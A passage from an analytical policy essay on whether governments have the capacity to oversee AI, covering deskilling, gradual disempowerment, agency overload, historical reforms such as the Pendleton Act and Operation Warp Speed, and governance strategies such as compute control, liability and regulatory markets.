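By this test, American oversight is weak mostly by choice. FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* reports that about 15 federal agencies have committed more than $5 billion to the Genesis Mission, a programme to speed up science with AI. Even spread over ten years, that money would come to 50 times CAISSI's budget each year. The government organised this programme within a year, so it could also find a director for a small testing centre.

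Medical device regulation is further evidence that the United States can oversee AI when it wants to. By early 2025 the Food and Drug Administration had authorised more than 1,250 devices that use AI, most of them for reading medical scans. It can recall a device, and it lets companies agree with it in advance on which later changes will need no new review. Rost gave it his top rating for both accountability and the power to correct mistakes. But most of these devices do one narrow job that reviewers understand, and the agency had not yet authorised any that use generative AI.

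A lack of capacity better explains Congress's inaction on AI. Congress hasn't passed a new budget for the Genesis Mission either, although Republicans controlled both chambers and the White House in 2026. Many members want to act on AI and most voters say they would approve, but the filibuster and the veto let a minority stop them. The president's opposition is a choice, but it can stop a popular bill only because the system gives several actors the power to block legislation.

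Europe's delays are also due in large part to a lack of capacity. The same governments that were late in naming regulators have been late in building computing power that their leaders want, because slow national budget procedures have delayed a €30 billion plan for seven AI computing centres. But some of the delay was a choice, as some leaders became less eager to enforce the Act for fear of falling behind the United States and China.

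The British government has built expertise in advanced AI but hasn't given its AI Security Institute legal powers. It promised legislation on frontier AI, but Parliament had passed none by early 2026. Ministers have the votes to pass a law and few others could block it, so the lack of one looks like a choice. They have also been trying to attract American investment and stay close to the United States.

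Most of this record shows a decline relative to the technology. Britain, the EU and the United States had no public body for testing frontier AI in early 2023. Their ability to examine and judge these systems has since grown from almost nothing, but the systems have improved much faster. The American centre is an exception, because it has stopped publishing reports on the safety of AI systems.

Political choices can also leave a government without the capacity it needs later. If the new Congress passed the FRONTIER Act in 2027, companies would have to disclose how they use AI to build more AI, and someone in government would have to understand the disclosures. CAISI is the obvious candidate, but it has had a year of departures and no permanent leader, so it would need time to hire people who could do this.

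## Will AI weaken institutions further or help to repair them?

AI has begun to add work for courts and public agencies, which must read and check the documents people write with it. It has also begun to save officials some time, but both effects are still small. The worst fears, such as officials losing their skills or states ceasing to depend on their citizens, are mostly projections, and so are the largest promised savings.

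### Expertise and judgement

*How AI Destroys Institutions* (Hartzog and Silbey, 2025) makes the broadest case that AI will weaken institutions. The two law professors argue that AI damages courts, universities and the press even when people use it as intended. Staff who hand tasks to AI get less practice, and newcomers have fewer experienced colleagues to learn from. Someone also has to find and fix the AI's mistakes.

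AI also changes how institutions make decisions. Hartzog and Silbey point out that if an insurer uses AI to choose which medical bills to pay, a refused patient may learn only that treatment now costs more. Patients can't challenge a rule they can't see, and employees who no longer apply the rule have fewer chances to notice that it is unfair. People who deal with machines instead of colleagues also miss out on the arguments that help an institution adapt. If Hartzog and Silbey are right, AI will most harm institutions' ability to correct their mistakes.

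The clearest evidence of lost skill comes from medicine. In a 2025 study, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues followed four Polish clinics that had started using AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. In examinations without AI, doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4 percent of patients before the clinics adopted it and 22.4 percent afterwards. This was not a randomised trial, so the patients or the doctors' workload may also have changed.

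The evidence on office work is weaker. Hartzog and Silbey cite a survey of people who use AI at work. Those who trusted the AI more reported thinking less critically about its answers. But people are poor judges of their own thinking, and thinking less about a routine email may do no harm.

AI has already caused errors in courts. Schneier on Security's *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?* reports that judges have used it openly since 2023, when a Colombian judge consulted it for a ruling. In 2025 two American federal judges withdrew rulings that contained invented quotations and other mistakes, and later told the Senate that their staff had used AI to draft the rulings. Lawyers had spotted the errors within weeks, so the usual means of correction still worked.

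Correction took much longer in the Netherlands, where tax officials used automated risk scores to look for benefit fraud. Hartzog and Silbey cite a figure of 30,000 parents falsely accused. The scandal brought down the government in 2021, years after the first accusations. Harsh laws and unsympathetic officials were also to blame, but the automated scores made it harder for parents to find out why they were under suspicion.

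AI could weaken institutions in ways that governance indices miss. Yao (2026), in *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?*, describes "capacity dissolution", in which an institution's work still looks good but the people responsible for it can no longer explain or challenge it. For example, a benefits office might decide claims faster and more accurately while its caseworkers forget the reasons for the rules. An index based on results would record an improvement. Yao's argument is conceptual, and nobody has yet shown how common such cases are.

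These examples show that AI can weaken expertise, but Hartzog and Silbey make the stronger claim that it will. Andrew Perlman notes, in a reply whose abstract appears in Indisputably's *Will AI Destroy Institutions?*, that Hartzog and Silbey treat the harms as features of the technology rather than faults that better governance could fix. This is the weakest part of their case, because institutions can automate work and still require people to maintain their skills. Airlines, for example, have used autopilots for decades and still make pilots practise flying by hand.

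### How a state could come to need its citizens less

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a slower and larger change. Gradual disempowerment is a slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces human participation. For the state, their argument has roughly five steps:

1. Governments need their citizens' work, taxes and military service, which gives them a reason to educate people and grant them political rights.
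2. AI takes over more of the work, so the companies that run it provide more of the tax revenue.
3. Governments replace clerks, police officers and soldiers with AI because it is cheaper, because rival states are doing so, and because AI doesn't take bribes or refuse orders.
4. Strikes, tax resistance and protests lose their force, because the state can function without the people taking part.
5. Governments can ignore their citizens at little cost. Elections continue, but officials rely on AI to write and interpret laws that few people understand.

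This outcome can come about without anyone planning it. Suppose a government gets $80 billion of its $100 billion revenue from ordinary people's wages and spending. A crackdown that makes people work and spend 10 percent less costs the government $8 billion. If AI companies later provide $90 billion and ordinary people only $10 billion, the same crackdown costs $1 billion.

Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government with rentier states, which get much of their income from sources such as oil and so depend less on taxpayers. The comparison only partly supports their argument. The political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over long periods and found that growing reliance on oil and minerals did not generally make them more autocratic. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one.

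Voters can also keep their influence when the economy no longer needs their work, as pensioners do in most democracies. But pensioners live in states whose soldiers and officials are human and can refuse illegal orders. AI could remove this safeguard by replacing those soldiers and officials, even in a country that was democratic when the technology arrived.

A government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income, but Kulveit and colleagues warn that this would only shift the problem. People would then depend on the state for their living, while the state depended less on them.

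Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, reaches a similar conclusion from economics. He argues that the owners of capital have always needed workers, and that if AI ends this dependence, elites will have a reason to undo reforms such as public education. He presents this as an unlikely but extreme outcome, and thinks AI could instead bring great abundance.

The first step of the argument is still true. Kulveit and colleagues report that labour's share of American GDP has stayed at about 60 percent for over a century. If their argument is right, that share should eventually fall, and governments should rely less on taxing wages.

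### Sahoo's model of delegation

Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, turns part of this argument into equations. The model is set after the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do almost any mental task as well as people can. In the main equation,

next year's capacity = this year's capacity × (1 − δ × D − α)

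Capacity here means people's ability to contest and change the AI's recommendations. D is the share of decisions they delegate to AI, and δ is the yearly loss that full delegation causes. The further loss α applies only when people don't use the capacity they still have. Sahoo sets δ at 8 percent and α at 9 percent.

An institution that delegates a quarter of its decisions and still uses its capacity loses 2 percent of that capacity a year, so it has about two-thirds left after 20 years. One that delegates all its decisions and stops using its capacity loses 17 percent a year and has about 2 percent left after 20 years.

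Sahoo also assumes that people delegate more as their capacity falls, which reduces their capacity further. Below a certain threshold, rebuilding takes so many resources that institutions no longer attempt it. In the main simulation, they reach this threshold after 15 to 20 years. With slower assumed rates of loss, they reach it after 40 or 50 years, and with faster ones, after 8 to 12. Formal procedures for contesting AI decisions delay reaching the threshold but don't prevent it.

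Sahoo's results come from a simulation with assumed parameters, not from measurements of any government that uses AI. The rates are taken from research on topics such as outsourcing, prison privatisation and forgetting. The only historical check uses American federal spending, and its figures are inconsistent. It describes $150 billion of spending on prevention in 2007 as about 86 percent of the federal total, but the government spent about $2.7 trillion that year, so the share would have been closer to 5 percent.

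Capacity also can't grow in the equation, so any steady delegation eventually wears it away, however high it starts. A true tipping point requires some way for capacity to recover, such as training.

Suppose capacity runs from 0 to 100, people delegate 1 percent of decisions for each point of capacity they have lost, and training adds 1.5 points a year. Suppose also that δ stays at 8 percent and α can be ignored. At a capacity of 80, delegation removes about 1.3 points a year, so capacity recovers. At 70, it removes about 1.7 points, so capacity falls until it settles at 25. The tipping point is 75. If training added more than 2 points a year, capacity would recover from any level. Whether the loss is irreversible thus depends heavily on how much institutions train their people, which Sahoo's equation leaves out.

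### Overloading courts and agencies

Kulveit and colleagues fear that the state will no longer need its citizens, while the economist Samuel Hammond fears that it will become too weak to govern. Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025), in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, treat these as two ways of leaving Acemoglu and Robinson's "narrow corridor", in which state and society stay in balance. AI could help make a state despotic by improving its surveillance and control. It could also cause a state to lose its legitimacy to private groups that have powerful AI.

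Hammond explained the second danger in the Foundation for American Innovation's *AI and Leviathan* (2023). He argues that governments do many jobs because private parties would find it too hard to bargain over them. For example, taxing a polluter is easier than getting thousands of its neighbours to negotiate with it. If AI makes bargaining and monitoring easy, private organisations can take over more of these jobs. They also face fewer constitutional limits than governments and can adopt AI faster.

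Ride-hailing is his small-scale example. In New York, taxis' share of trips fell from about 90 percent to about 10 percent in five years, and companies such as Uber took over much of a public commission's work of checking drivers and prices. In the same Foundation for American Innovation series, Hammond projects that between 2032 and 2035 some American agencies will receive more requests than they can handle, as a website does in a denial-of-service attack. He expects AI-assisted lawsuits to overwhelm the courts in the same years.

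There are early signs of such overload. In July 2025 the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, said it would limit each researcher to six grant applications a year. It said AI tools might have generated some applications, and that one researcher had submitted more than 40 in a single round. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher, keeps a database of court cases in which judges found that someone had relied on material invented by AI. By the end of 2025 it held more than 500 cases, many involving people without a lawyer. But these cases are a tiny share of all litigation, and the database counts errors, so it doesn't show whether AI has led to more lawsuits.

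AI may make public consultations easier to distort. In June 2025 a regional air-quality agency in southern California received more than 20,000 emails against a plan to phase out gas heaters, and its board then narrowly rejected the plan. The Los Angeles Times later reported that the emails came through a company that advertises AI-powered campaigning, and that some of the supposed senders denied writing to the agency. Gas companies and many real residents also opposed the plan, so the emails may not have changed the result.

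People could flood a public consultation with fake comments before modern AI. New York's attorney general found that nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments sent to a federal agency about internet rules in 2017 were fake. But many were copies, which software can group together. AI can write thousands of different letters, so officials can't easily tell whether they come from one campaign or from thousands of individuals.

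Even a modest increase in applications can overwhelm an agency with little spare capacity. Suppose an agency receives 900 applications a month and can process 1,000. If AI raises the number of applications by 30 percent, to 1,170, the agency's backlog grows by 170 a month. If AI also lets its staff work 20 percent faster, they can process 1,200 and no backlog forms. The outcome depends on whether AI helps the agency about as much as it helps the applicants.

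Agencies can also limit access, as the National Institutes of Health did. Caps, fees and identity checks are quick to introduce and don't require AI. But they exclude some people with good reasons to apply or complain, including people who, with AI's help, can write a proper legal claim for the first time. An increase in lawsuits might partly mean that more people can use their rights.

Some of Hammond's own evidence suggests that easier monitoring could strengthen governments. He cites the economists Nicola Mastrorocco and Edoardo Teso, who found that railways and the telegraph helped the American federal bureaucracy grow in the nineteenth century by making distant officials easier to supervise.

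### Measured gains in public administration

The case that AI could help repair institutions starts from how badly some agencies already perform. In *AI meets the cascade of rigidity*, Pahlka (2024) considers reduced state capacity a cause of many of the advanced democracies' other crises. Without AI, a claim at an agency with a long backlog may wait for months rather than receive a careful decision from an experienced official.

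In late 2024 the British government gave Microsoft's AI assistant, Copilot, to 20,000 civil servants, who reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day. But these estimates can be wrong, and the time saved may not go into useful work. Britain's Department for Business and Trade ran its own evaluation with 1,000 licences and found no robust evidence that time savings had raised productivity. Copilot helped staff summarise reports, but those who used it to analyse data in spreadsheets worked more slowly and less accurately.

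The gains look larger when AI does one well-defined task and staff check the results. A British government tool called Consult sorted more than 50,000 responses to a water industry review by theme in about two hours, at a cost of £240. Experts then spent 22 hours checking the results. The same kind of tool could help agencies handle the large volume of AI-written submissions, though sorting submissions by theme doesn't show which ones real people wrote.

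AI may also help governments clear away old procedures. San Francisco's city attorney worked with Stanford researchers on a tool that searched the city's laws for requirements that officials write reports. It found about 500, and in 2025 he proposed dropping or changing roughly a third of them. This is a direct, if small, remedy for the accumulation of procedure that Bagley describes. But the tool could only find the requirements, and elected politicians still had to approve the changes.

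Some of the best-measured improvements from AI are in weather forecasting. In February 2025 the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, which belongs to a group of European states, began running an AI model alongside its traditional one and reported that the AI model was up to 20 percent better on some measures. Forecasters can check their predictions within days and learn from thousands of past cases. Governments can't test a new pension law this way, so success in weather forecasting is weak evidence that AI will improve policy analysis.

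AI can also help a government make bad decisions faster. In 2025 the Trump administration's cost-cutting team used AI to look for contracts that the Department of Veterans Affairs could cancel. ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, found that the software read only the opening part of each contract and valued about 1,100 of them at $34 million each, although some were worth only thousands of dollars. Staff who knew the contracts could have noticed these errors, which is a reason not to treat AI as a replacement for the people an agency has lost.

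### AI as a mediator

The best-known experiments on AI and agreement tested the Habermas Machine, named after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who wrote about how free discussion can make political decisions legitimate. Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind published the results in *Science* in 2024. In the experiments, 5,734 people in Britain, mostly in groups of about five, considered questions such as whether to lower the voting age.

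Each participant first wrote down an opinion. A language model used these opinions to draft several statements that the group might accept. A second model predicted how each member would rank the drafts, and a voting rule combined the predicted rankings to choose one. Participants then criticised the chosen statement, and the system used their criticisms to revise it.

For comparison, some participants acted as mediators and wrote statements for their groups. Participants preferred the AI's statement to the human mediator's 56 percent of the time, and outside judges also rated the AI's statements as clearer and fairer. After the AI-mediated discussions, agreement within groups rose by about 8 percentage points on average. The AI's successful statements also included dissenting views, so it didn't achieve this just by siding with the majority. An online citizens' assembly representative of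 the British population produced similar results.

A preference of 56 to 44 is a modest advantage, and the human mediators were not professionals. The main attraction of an AI mediator is that it is cheap enough for a government to run thousands of such discussions at once. But the system could not check facts, so a group could agree on a false statement.

Turning agreement into a decision is harder. The participants had nothing to lose by compromising, and no lobbyist or party leader was punishing them for it. A better-worded statement of common ground wouldn't overcome a filibuster. AI mediation seems more useful where officials have the power to act but don't know what people would accept.

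Bowling Green, Kentucky, tried something similar in early 2025. Nearly 8,000 residents, about a tenth of the population, submitted ideas for the city's future and voted on each other's, and AI tools helped summarise the results. The exercise showed that many people will take part, and that they agreed on many proposals. The results were advisory, so the exercise is weaker evidence that such tools help a city carry out proposals.

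### Whether governments adopt AI more slowly

Hammond's argument depends on public bodies adopting AI more slowly than the people and companies they deal with. They probably do, although few studies compare the two directly. The OECD concluded in 2025 that governments were behind the private sector. One reason is that anyone can start using a chatbot in an afternoon, while an agency has to buy one, check its security and connect it to the agency's records. According to a parliamentary committee, about 28 percent of the British central government's computer systems were outdated in 2024.

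In an interview with Forethought, a research organisation, Hammond discussed Estonia's digital government as a model. Estonia connected its agencies' databases long before generative AI existed, and other governments may have to do this slower work before AI can help them much.

Adoption has been speeding up, however. The Government Accountability Office found that 11 US federal agencies reported 571 uses of AI in 2023 and 1,110 in 2024. Uses of generative AI, the kind that writes text or makes images, rose from 32 to 282. These counts don't measure how much work AI does for the agencies, since a small pilot and a nationwide system each count as one use.

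Employees also don't always wait for their organisations to adopt AI. In a survey of 938 British public-service workers in late 2023, researchers at the Alan Turing Institute found that 22 percent already used generative AI at work. Informal use narrows the gap in adoption, but managers may not know which decisions AI has influenced.

The gap is probably widest between AI developers and the bodies that oversee them. Developers can use their newest systems before anyone else, while several of those bodies are already short of staff.

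Faster adoption of AI would help governments cope with overload, but it could also speed up the loss of skill and make states less dependent on human officials. The risk depends on the task. If software puts a consultation response under the wrong theme, staff can find the error by checking a sample. If it wrongly stops someone's benefits, that person needs an official who understands the decision and has the power to reverse it.

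## Can capacity be rebuilt in time, and what should be done if it cannot?

Governments have rebuilt weak institutions before, but general reform has usually taken a decade or more. Emergency programmes can be much faster, though they tend to do one job and then disband. If much more powerful AI arrives within a few years, most institutions will have to govern it with roughly the capacity they have now. Strategies that demand less of institutions therefore matter as much as reform.

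### Slow reform in the United States and Estonia

For much of the nineteenth century, American politicians gave federal jobs to their supporters, so thousands of clerks and postmasters could lose their jobs after an election. In 1881 a disappointed job seeker shot President James Garfield. The National Archives' *Pendleton Act (1883)* recounts that Congress responded in January 1883 with a law that made merit the basis for filling some federal jobs. Republicans also had a self-interested reason to support the law, because they had lost the House of Representatives in 1882 and merit rules would make it harder for a Democratic president to replace the people they had appointed.

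The Pendleton Act initially covered only 14,000 of 133,000 federal employees, according to Government Executive (2022). Presidents, but not the commission that ran the merit system, could extend it to other jobs. They often did so shortly before leaving office, to protect officials they had appointed. By 1897 merit rules covered 86,000 jobs, almost half of the total, according to the American Institute in Taiwan's *Backgrounder on the Pendleton Act*. By 1921 they covered four-fifths.

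The government was growing so fast that the number of patronage jobs also rose, from 118,000 in 1883 to 150,000 in 1901. Someone who counted only those jobs could have concluded that the reform was failing.

The reform improved some services long before it reached the whole government. Aneja and Xu (2024), in *Strengthening State Capacity*, used post office records from 1875 to 1901 to study cities that came under the merit rules in two waves. The reform reduced delivery errors and raised productivity. The gains were largest in election years, when the new rules kept politicians from replacing as many staff.

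Estonia started from a worse position and moved faster. It regained its independence from the Soviet Union in August 1991, and in June 1992 it introduced its own currency and adopted a new constitution. In 1997 it began a programme to bring computers and internet access to schools. In 2001 it launched X-Road, the system its agencies use to exchange data, and in 2002 it began issuing digital identity cards.

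Estonians did this with little money, since their economy produced only about $4 billion a year in the mid-1990s. But they had other advantages. Independence had removed the old regime's leaders, agencies had few old computer systems to replace, and banks wanted their customers online. The European Union also offered membership in return for specific reforms. An old democracy can't easily reproduce these conditions. The upheaval of independence wasn't enough by itself, because most other former Soviet republics went through it without building such a capable state.

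### Operation Warp Speed

Developing a vaccine can take ten years or longer, according to GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2020). The American government announced Operation Warp Speed on 15 May 2020, aiming to produce 300 million doses of COVID-19 vaccine and have the first ready by January 2021. The first Americans outside clinical trials received a vaccine on 14 December 2020, seven months after the announcement.

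The programme saved time by accepting financial risk. Companies overlapped the phases of their clinical trials and started large-scale manufacturing before they knew whether their vaccines worked. The government shared the cost of possible failure and supported six vaccines based on several methods. If each vaccine had a 40 percent chance of success and the chances were independent, the probability that at least one would work would be about 95 percent. The true figure would be lower, because vaccines that use the same method may fail for the same reason.

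The programme also had unusual powers, which GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021) describes. The drug regulator could authorise a vaccine for emergency use before full approval. Under the Defense Production Act, officials put 18 supply contracts ahead of other customers' orders. Army engineers oversaw the expansion of factories, and the State Department sped up visas for foreign technicians.

Agencies had committed about $13 billion by the end of 2020. *Rules for Operating at Warp Speed*, in the American policy magazine *Issues in Science and Technology*, puts the spending at $18 billion in less than a year. By March 2021, agencies had committed $12.5 billion through flexible contracts, without the usual congressional oversight and public reporting.

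| | US civil service | Estonia | Operation Warp Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 38 years to cover four-fifths of federal jobs | About 10 years to build the basic digital state | 7 months to the first vaccinations |
| Powers | Presidents could extend merit rules to more jobs | A new constitution and new laws | Emergency authorisation, priority orders and flexible contracts |
| Money | A small commission | Little, from a very small economy | About $13 billion committed by the end of 2020 |
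| What made it possible | An assassination, and a party's fear of losing jobs | Independence and the prospect of EU membership | A pandemic, earlier research and a clear goal |
| What lasted | A professional civil service | A capable digital state | The vaccines, but not the organisation |

Warp Speed's success had limits. The programme missed its production goal, as companies had released only 63.7 million doses by the end of January 2021. Pfizer and its German partner BioNTech developed one of the first two authorised vaccines without the programme's money, though the government had promised to buy doses.

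A government could use some of the same methods to set up a testing centre for AI or to pay for safety research. But the Institute for Progress' *How to Reuse the Operation Warp Speed Model* attributes much of the programme's success to its measurable goal of producing at least one safe and effective vaccine by the end of 2020. No test can show that an AI system is safe in the way that a clinical trial can show that a vaccine works. In Statecraft's interview *How to Replicate Operation Warp Speed*, Alex Azar, who was health secretary at the time, also calls it a "genuine challenge" to reproduce the urgency and funding outside an emergency.

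The organisation dissolved on 31 December 2021, according to Inside Government Contracts' *New GAO Report HHS Faces Outstanding Issues as It Assumes Vaccine Responsibilities* (2022). Auditors had already warned that the health department hadn't made sure it had enough staff to take over. This suggests that Warp Speed mostly borrowed capacity from the army, companies and other agencies. Borrowing suits a single project, but a government would have to examine new AI systems for as long as companies keep making them.

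### Reform programmes now under way

In October 2026 the OECD published *Government Unstuck*, a reform agenda based on data from 40 countries. It recommends simpler rules and services, better use of AI, more citizen participation, and changes to procurement, budgeting and the civil service. It also proposes a way to measure whether reforms are working. Governments need this because, as the OECD acknowledges, they appear stuck "despite many ongoing reforms". Until they have such measurements, they can't tell which promising practices are worth copying.

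The OECD held a forum on the agenda in Paris on 12 October (OECD, 2026). Swissinfo's *Why Switzerland is missing from the debate over trust in government* criticises speakers for mostly describing their own countries' achievements. An Irish official, for example, praised the citizens' assemblies whose proposals on same-sex marriage and abortion later won referendums. He didn't mention that the last assembly was three years ago and that the government has announced no more, so a successful experiment may end even though nobody has decided that it failed.

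The American "abundance" movement is more specific about what to remove. In its best-known text, *Abundance* (2025), the journalists Ezra Klein and Derek Thompson argue that well-meant rules have made it too hard to build homes, railways and clean energy, and that government should care more about results than procedure. A highway repair in Pennsylvania supports their argument. After part of the road collapsed in June 2023, the governor suspended the usual procurement rules, and traffic returned within 12 days. But the state could do this partly because it was repairing an existing road and everyone wanted it open.

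Sitaraman doubts that abundance would rebuild the state. If the government gives companies subsidies with few conditions, they may keep the money as profit and build only what they would have built anyway. They would also have a reason to lobby for the subsidies to continue. He fears that the campaign against procedure could weaken public support for essential regulation. Supporters of abundance would probably reply that a government that builds little loses public support too. Sitaraman accepts that adding conditions to every programme can slow it down.

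Abundance reforms could also speed up AI more than they improve oversight. The same kinds of permits that delay power lines can delay the data centres that train AI systems. A government that relaxed those permit requirements without hiring more AI specialists would have more AI development to oversee with no added capacity.

Other reformers want to rebuild expertise inside government. In *The Department of Now*, Moynihan proposes a department that would hire technologists, build digital services, review large contracts and take over failing projects. He wants Congress to create and oversee it, because the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, showed how much power comes with control over data and payment systems. By his account, DOGE removed about 20,000 technologists from government. The administration has since cut its initial hiring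 goal for a new technology corps from 1,000 engineers to 500.

Under Moynihan's proposal, one department would control the government's digital systems, so a president who wanted to misuse them would have fewer people to win over. Oversight by Congress reduces this risk only if Congress uses its powers.

None of these programmes is likely to transform a government quickly. Sitaraman thinks a real reversal of American decline would need a crisis, a backlash or generational change, and past political eras in the United States lasted 30 to 40 years. He advises reformers to write detailed plans before they win power, deliver visible results before the next election, and let agencies carry out the work instead of running it from the White House. The advice to plan ahead is the most useful for AI, because a serious accident could create support for reform that lasts only a few months.

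### Early and simple rules

A government that expects to lose capacity can write rules while it still has enough, and keep them simple enough for weaker successors to enforce. The 1967 Outer Space Treaty, for example, bans nuclear weapons in orbit. Governments agreed to it before anyone had put one there, and no country is known to have done so since.

Simple rules can even work better than complicated ones. *The Dog and the Frisbee* (2012), by Andrew Haldane and Vasileios Madouros of the Bank of England, defends simple rules in financial regulation. It found that a simple ratio of capital to total assets predicted which large banks failed in the 2008 crisis better than the official measure, which adjusted for the estimated risk of each asset.

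Something similar is possible for AI. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Officials can apply this threshold without settling how dangerous the model is. A rule can also set a safe default, such as forbidding a release until the developer submits certain test results. The default still holds if the legislature later deadlocks.

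Early rules need a legislature that can act once and officials or courts that can recognise a violation. They fail if technology changes in ways legislators didn't foresee. For example, developers can now improve a model's answers by letting it calculate for longer after training, which a limit on training calculations doesn't cover. A bad early rule may also survive for decades because nobody has the votes to repeal it.

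Even a simple rule needs someone to check compliance, as the Soviet Union's secret breach of the ban on biological weapons showed.

### Slowing the technology

The best-known call to slow AI is an open letter that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published in March 2023. It asked developers to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. No major developer paused. Supporters of slowing down want time for safety research and for institutions to catch up.

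The value of a delay depends on what happens to institutions during it. Suppose governing a new AI system well requires 80 units of capacity, institutions now have 50, and society delays the system for two years.

| Capacity during the delay | Capacity after two years | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|
| Grows by 10 units a year | 70 | 10 |
| Stays the same | 50 | 30 |
| Shrinks by 5 units a year | 40 | 40 |

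A third year would close the gap if capacity is growing, but if it is shrinking, institutions will be less prepared when the system arrives than they are today.

Delay can still help while capacity shrinks if the harm comes from using the system year after year. With a two-year delay, society avoids living with a gap of 30 units in the first year and 35 in the second, although the gap will be 40 after two years either way. But if the main danger is a single irreversible decision, such as which safety requirements to impose before release, it's better to make it while institutions still have 50 units of capacity than to wait until they have 40.

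The required capacity may also change during the delay. If safety research reduces it from 80 units to 60, the gap shrinks from 30 to 10 even though institutions haven't improved. If work on the technology continues elsewhere and raises the requirement by 10 units a year, institutions that gain 10 units a year will still be 30 short.

Slowing the technology mainly requires coordination, which is what governments currently do worst. One company can pause alone, but its rivals may use the time to overtake it. A pause can also fail if developers keep buying chips and improving their methods, because they might make a sudden leap when it ends. As Trammell and Aschenbrenner argued, slower progress also postpones technologies that could make the world safer.

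### Control through a few suppliers

A few suppliers are easier to watch than millions of users. Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues made this argument about AI chips in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Large collections of chips are hard to hide, officials can count them, and suppliers can refuse to sell them to particular buyers. The supply chain is also very narrow. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of those chips.

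This strategy suits a government that has kept a few good agencies. It needs customs officers, engineers who understand chips, investigators, and cooperation from the handful of countries where the suppliers are based. It doesn't need a capable state everywhere, or the consent of every country that uses AI.

Such control weakens over time. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, a system that takes 80,000 chips to train today would take 10,000 in two years and 1,250 in four. A regulator that could watch every cluster of 80,000 chips might miss many of the smaller ones. Export controls also give the excluded country a reason to build its own chip industry.

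Governments can also misuse the strategy or apply it inconsistently. Countries that host the suppliers may use their position for commercial advantage, and the United States has already approved large chip sales to Chinese buyers despite its own restrictions. Controlling suppliers therefore works better as a way to gain a few years than as a permanent system.

### Liability, insurance and private regulators

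Governments can also make companies pay for the harm they cause and leave them to work out how to prevent it. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil defends this approach in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Liability uses existing courts and doesn't require officials to know in advance which precautions are best.

Liability works badly for the largest disasters, because a company can't pay more than it has. Suppose an AI company is worth $50 billion, and its new system has a 1 percent chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, but the company expects to lose only $500 million. A precaution that costs $1 billion and halves the risk would save society $5 billion on average but save the company only $250 million, so the company has no financial reason to take it.

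Weil proposes letting courts award extra damages after smaller accidents if the company also risked something much worse. This requires judges who can tell a minor mishap from a near disaster, and it does nothing if the first serious accident is the catastrophe.

Compulsory insurance could lead companies to take precautions before an accident, because insurers lose money when their customers are careless. In the nineteenth century, an insurer in Hartford, Connecticut, inspected the steam boilers it covered. But insurers set prices from past losses, and an unprecedented catastrophe has none. In the 1950s, insurers were unwilling to cover the worst nuclear accidents, so Congress limited the nuclear industry's liability and promised public money.

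Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose a more ambitious use of private expertise in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). Their scheme has four steps:

1. The government decides what outcomes it wants, such as a maximum rate of a certain kind of accident.
2. It licenses private regulators that can show that their methods achieve those outcomes.
3. Every AI company above some threshold must buy the services of a licensed regulator and obey its rules.
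4. The government checks the private regulators and takes away the licences of those that fail.

The private regulators would compete to find cheaper and better methods, and they could pay enough to hire people who would otherwise work for AI companies. The government would also need fewer experts. If ten developers each need 20 full-time examiners, the government needs 200 people to regulate them directly. If the developers instead use four private regulators, each overseen by ten government supervisors, the government needs 40.

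The scheme still depends on those 40 people. AI companies would prefer a lenient regulator, so a private regulator that wants their business has a reason to be lenient. Before the 2008 crisis, banks paid credit rating agencies to assess their securities, and the agencies gave top ratings to many that later collapsed. Hadfield and Clark recognise this danger and rely on the government to police the regulators.

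An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that better rules for auditors can help. Factories there normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013) tested a system that assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund, and randomly checked their readings. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit, and the factories they audited cut their pollution. But random assignment would remove much of the competition that Hadfield and Clark want.

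Even honest private regulators would be hard to judge on rare disasters. Suppose the government will accept one catastrophe in 1,000 years, and a lax regulator allows a risk ten times as high. That regulator would still have about a 90 percent chance of no catastrophe in its first ten years. The government would have to assess the regulator's methods instead of its record, which takes the kind of expertise that regulatory markets are supposed to let the government do without.

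### Central authority and the objection to it

If many actors can block a decision, one solution is to let fewer of them decide. Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis (2023) proposed an international consortium that would be the only organisation in the world allowed to develop the most advanced AI. Bostrom's argument about vulnerable worlds also gives a reason to strengthen global governance, although he doesn't claim that doing so would be worth the risk overall.

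Central authority needs more capacity than any of the other strategies, because the authority must detect secret projects, enforce its decisions against powerful states, and stay honest for decades. Governments have rarely agreed to anything like it. In 1946 the United States proposed that an international body control dangerous nuclear activities everywhere. The Soviet Union refused, partly because the Americans would have kept their bombs until the new system was working.

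In *Democratising Risk* (2021), the existential risk researchers Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp object to concentrating power for this purpose. They argue that the field has relied on the values and speculative estimates of a small, unrepresentative group. If this group persuades governments that humanity may be about to die out, almost any measure can seem justified, including mass surveillance. Rulers could keep these powers for their own ends. Cremer and Kemp want a much wider range of people to help decide which risks are acceptable and what to do about them.

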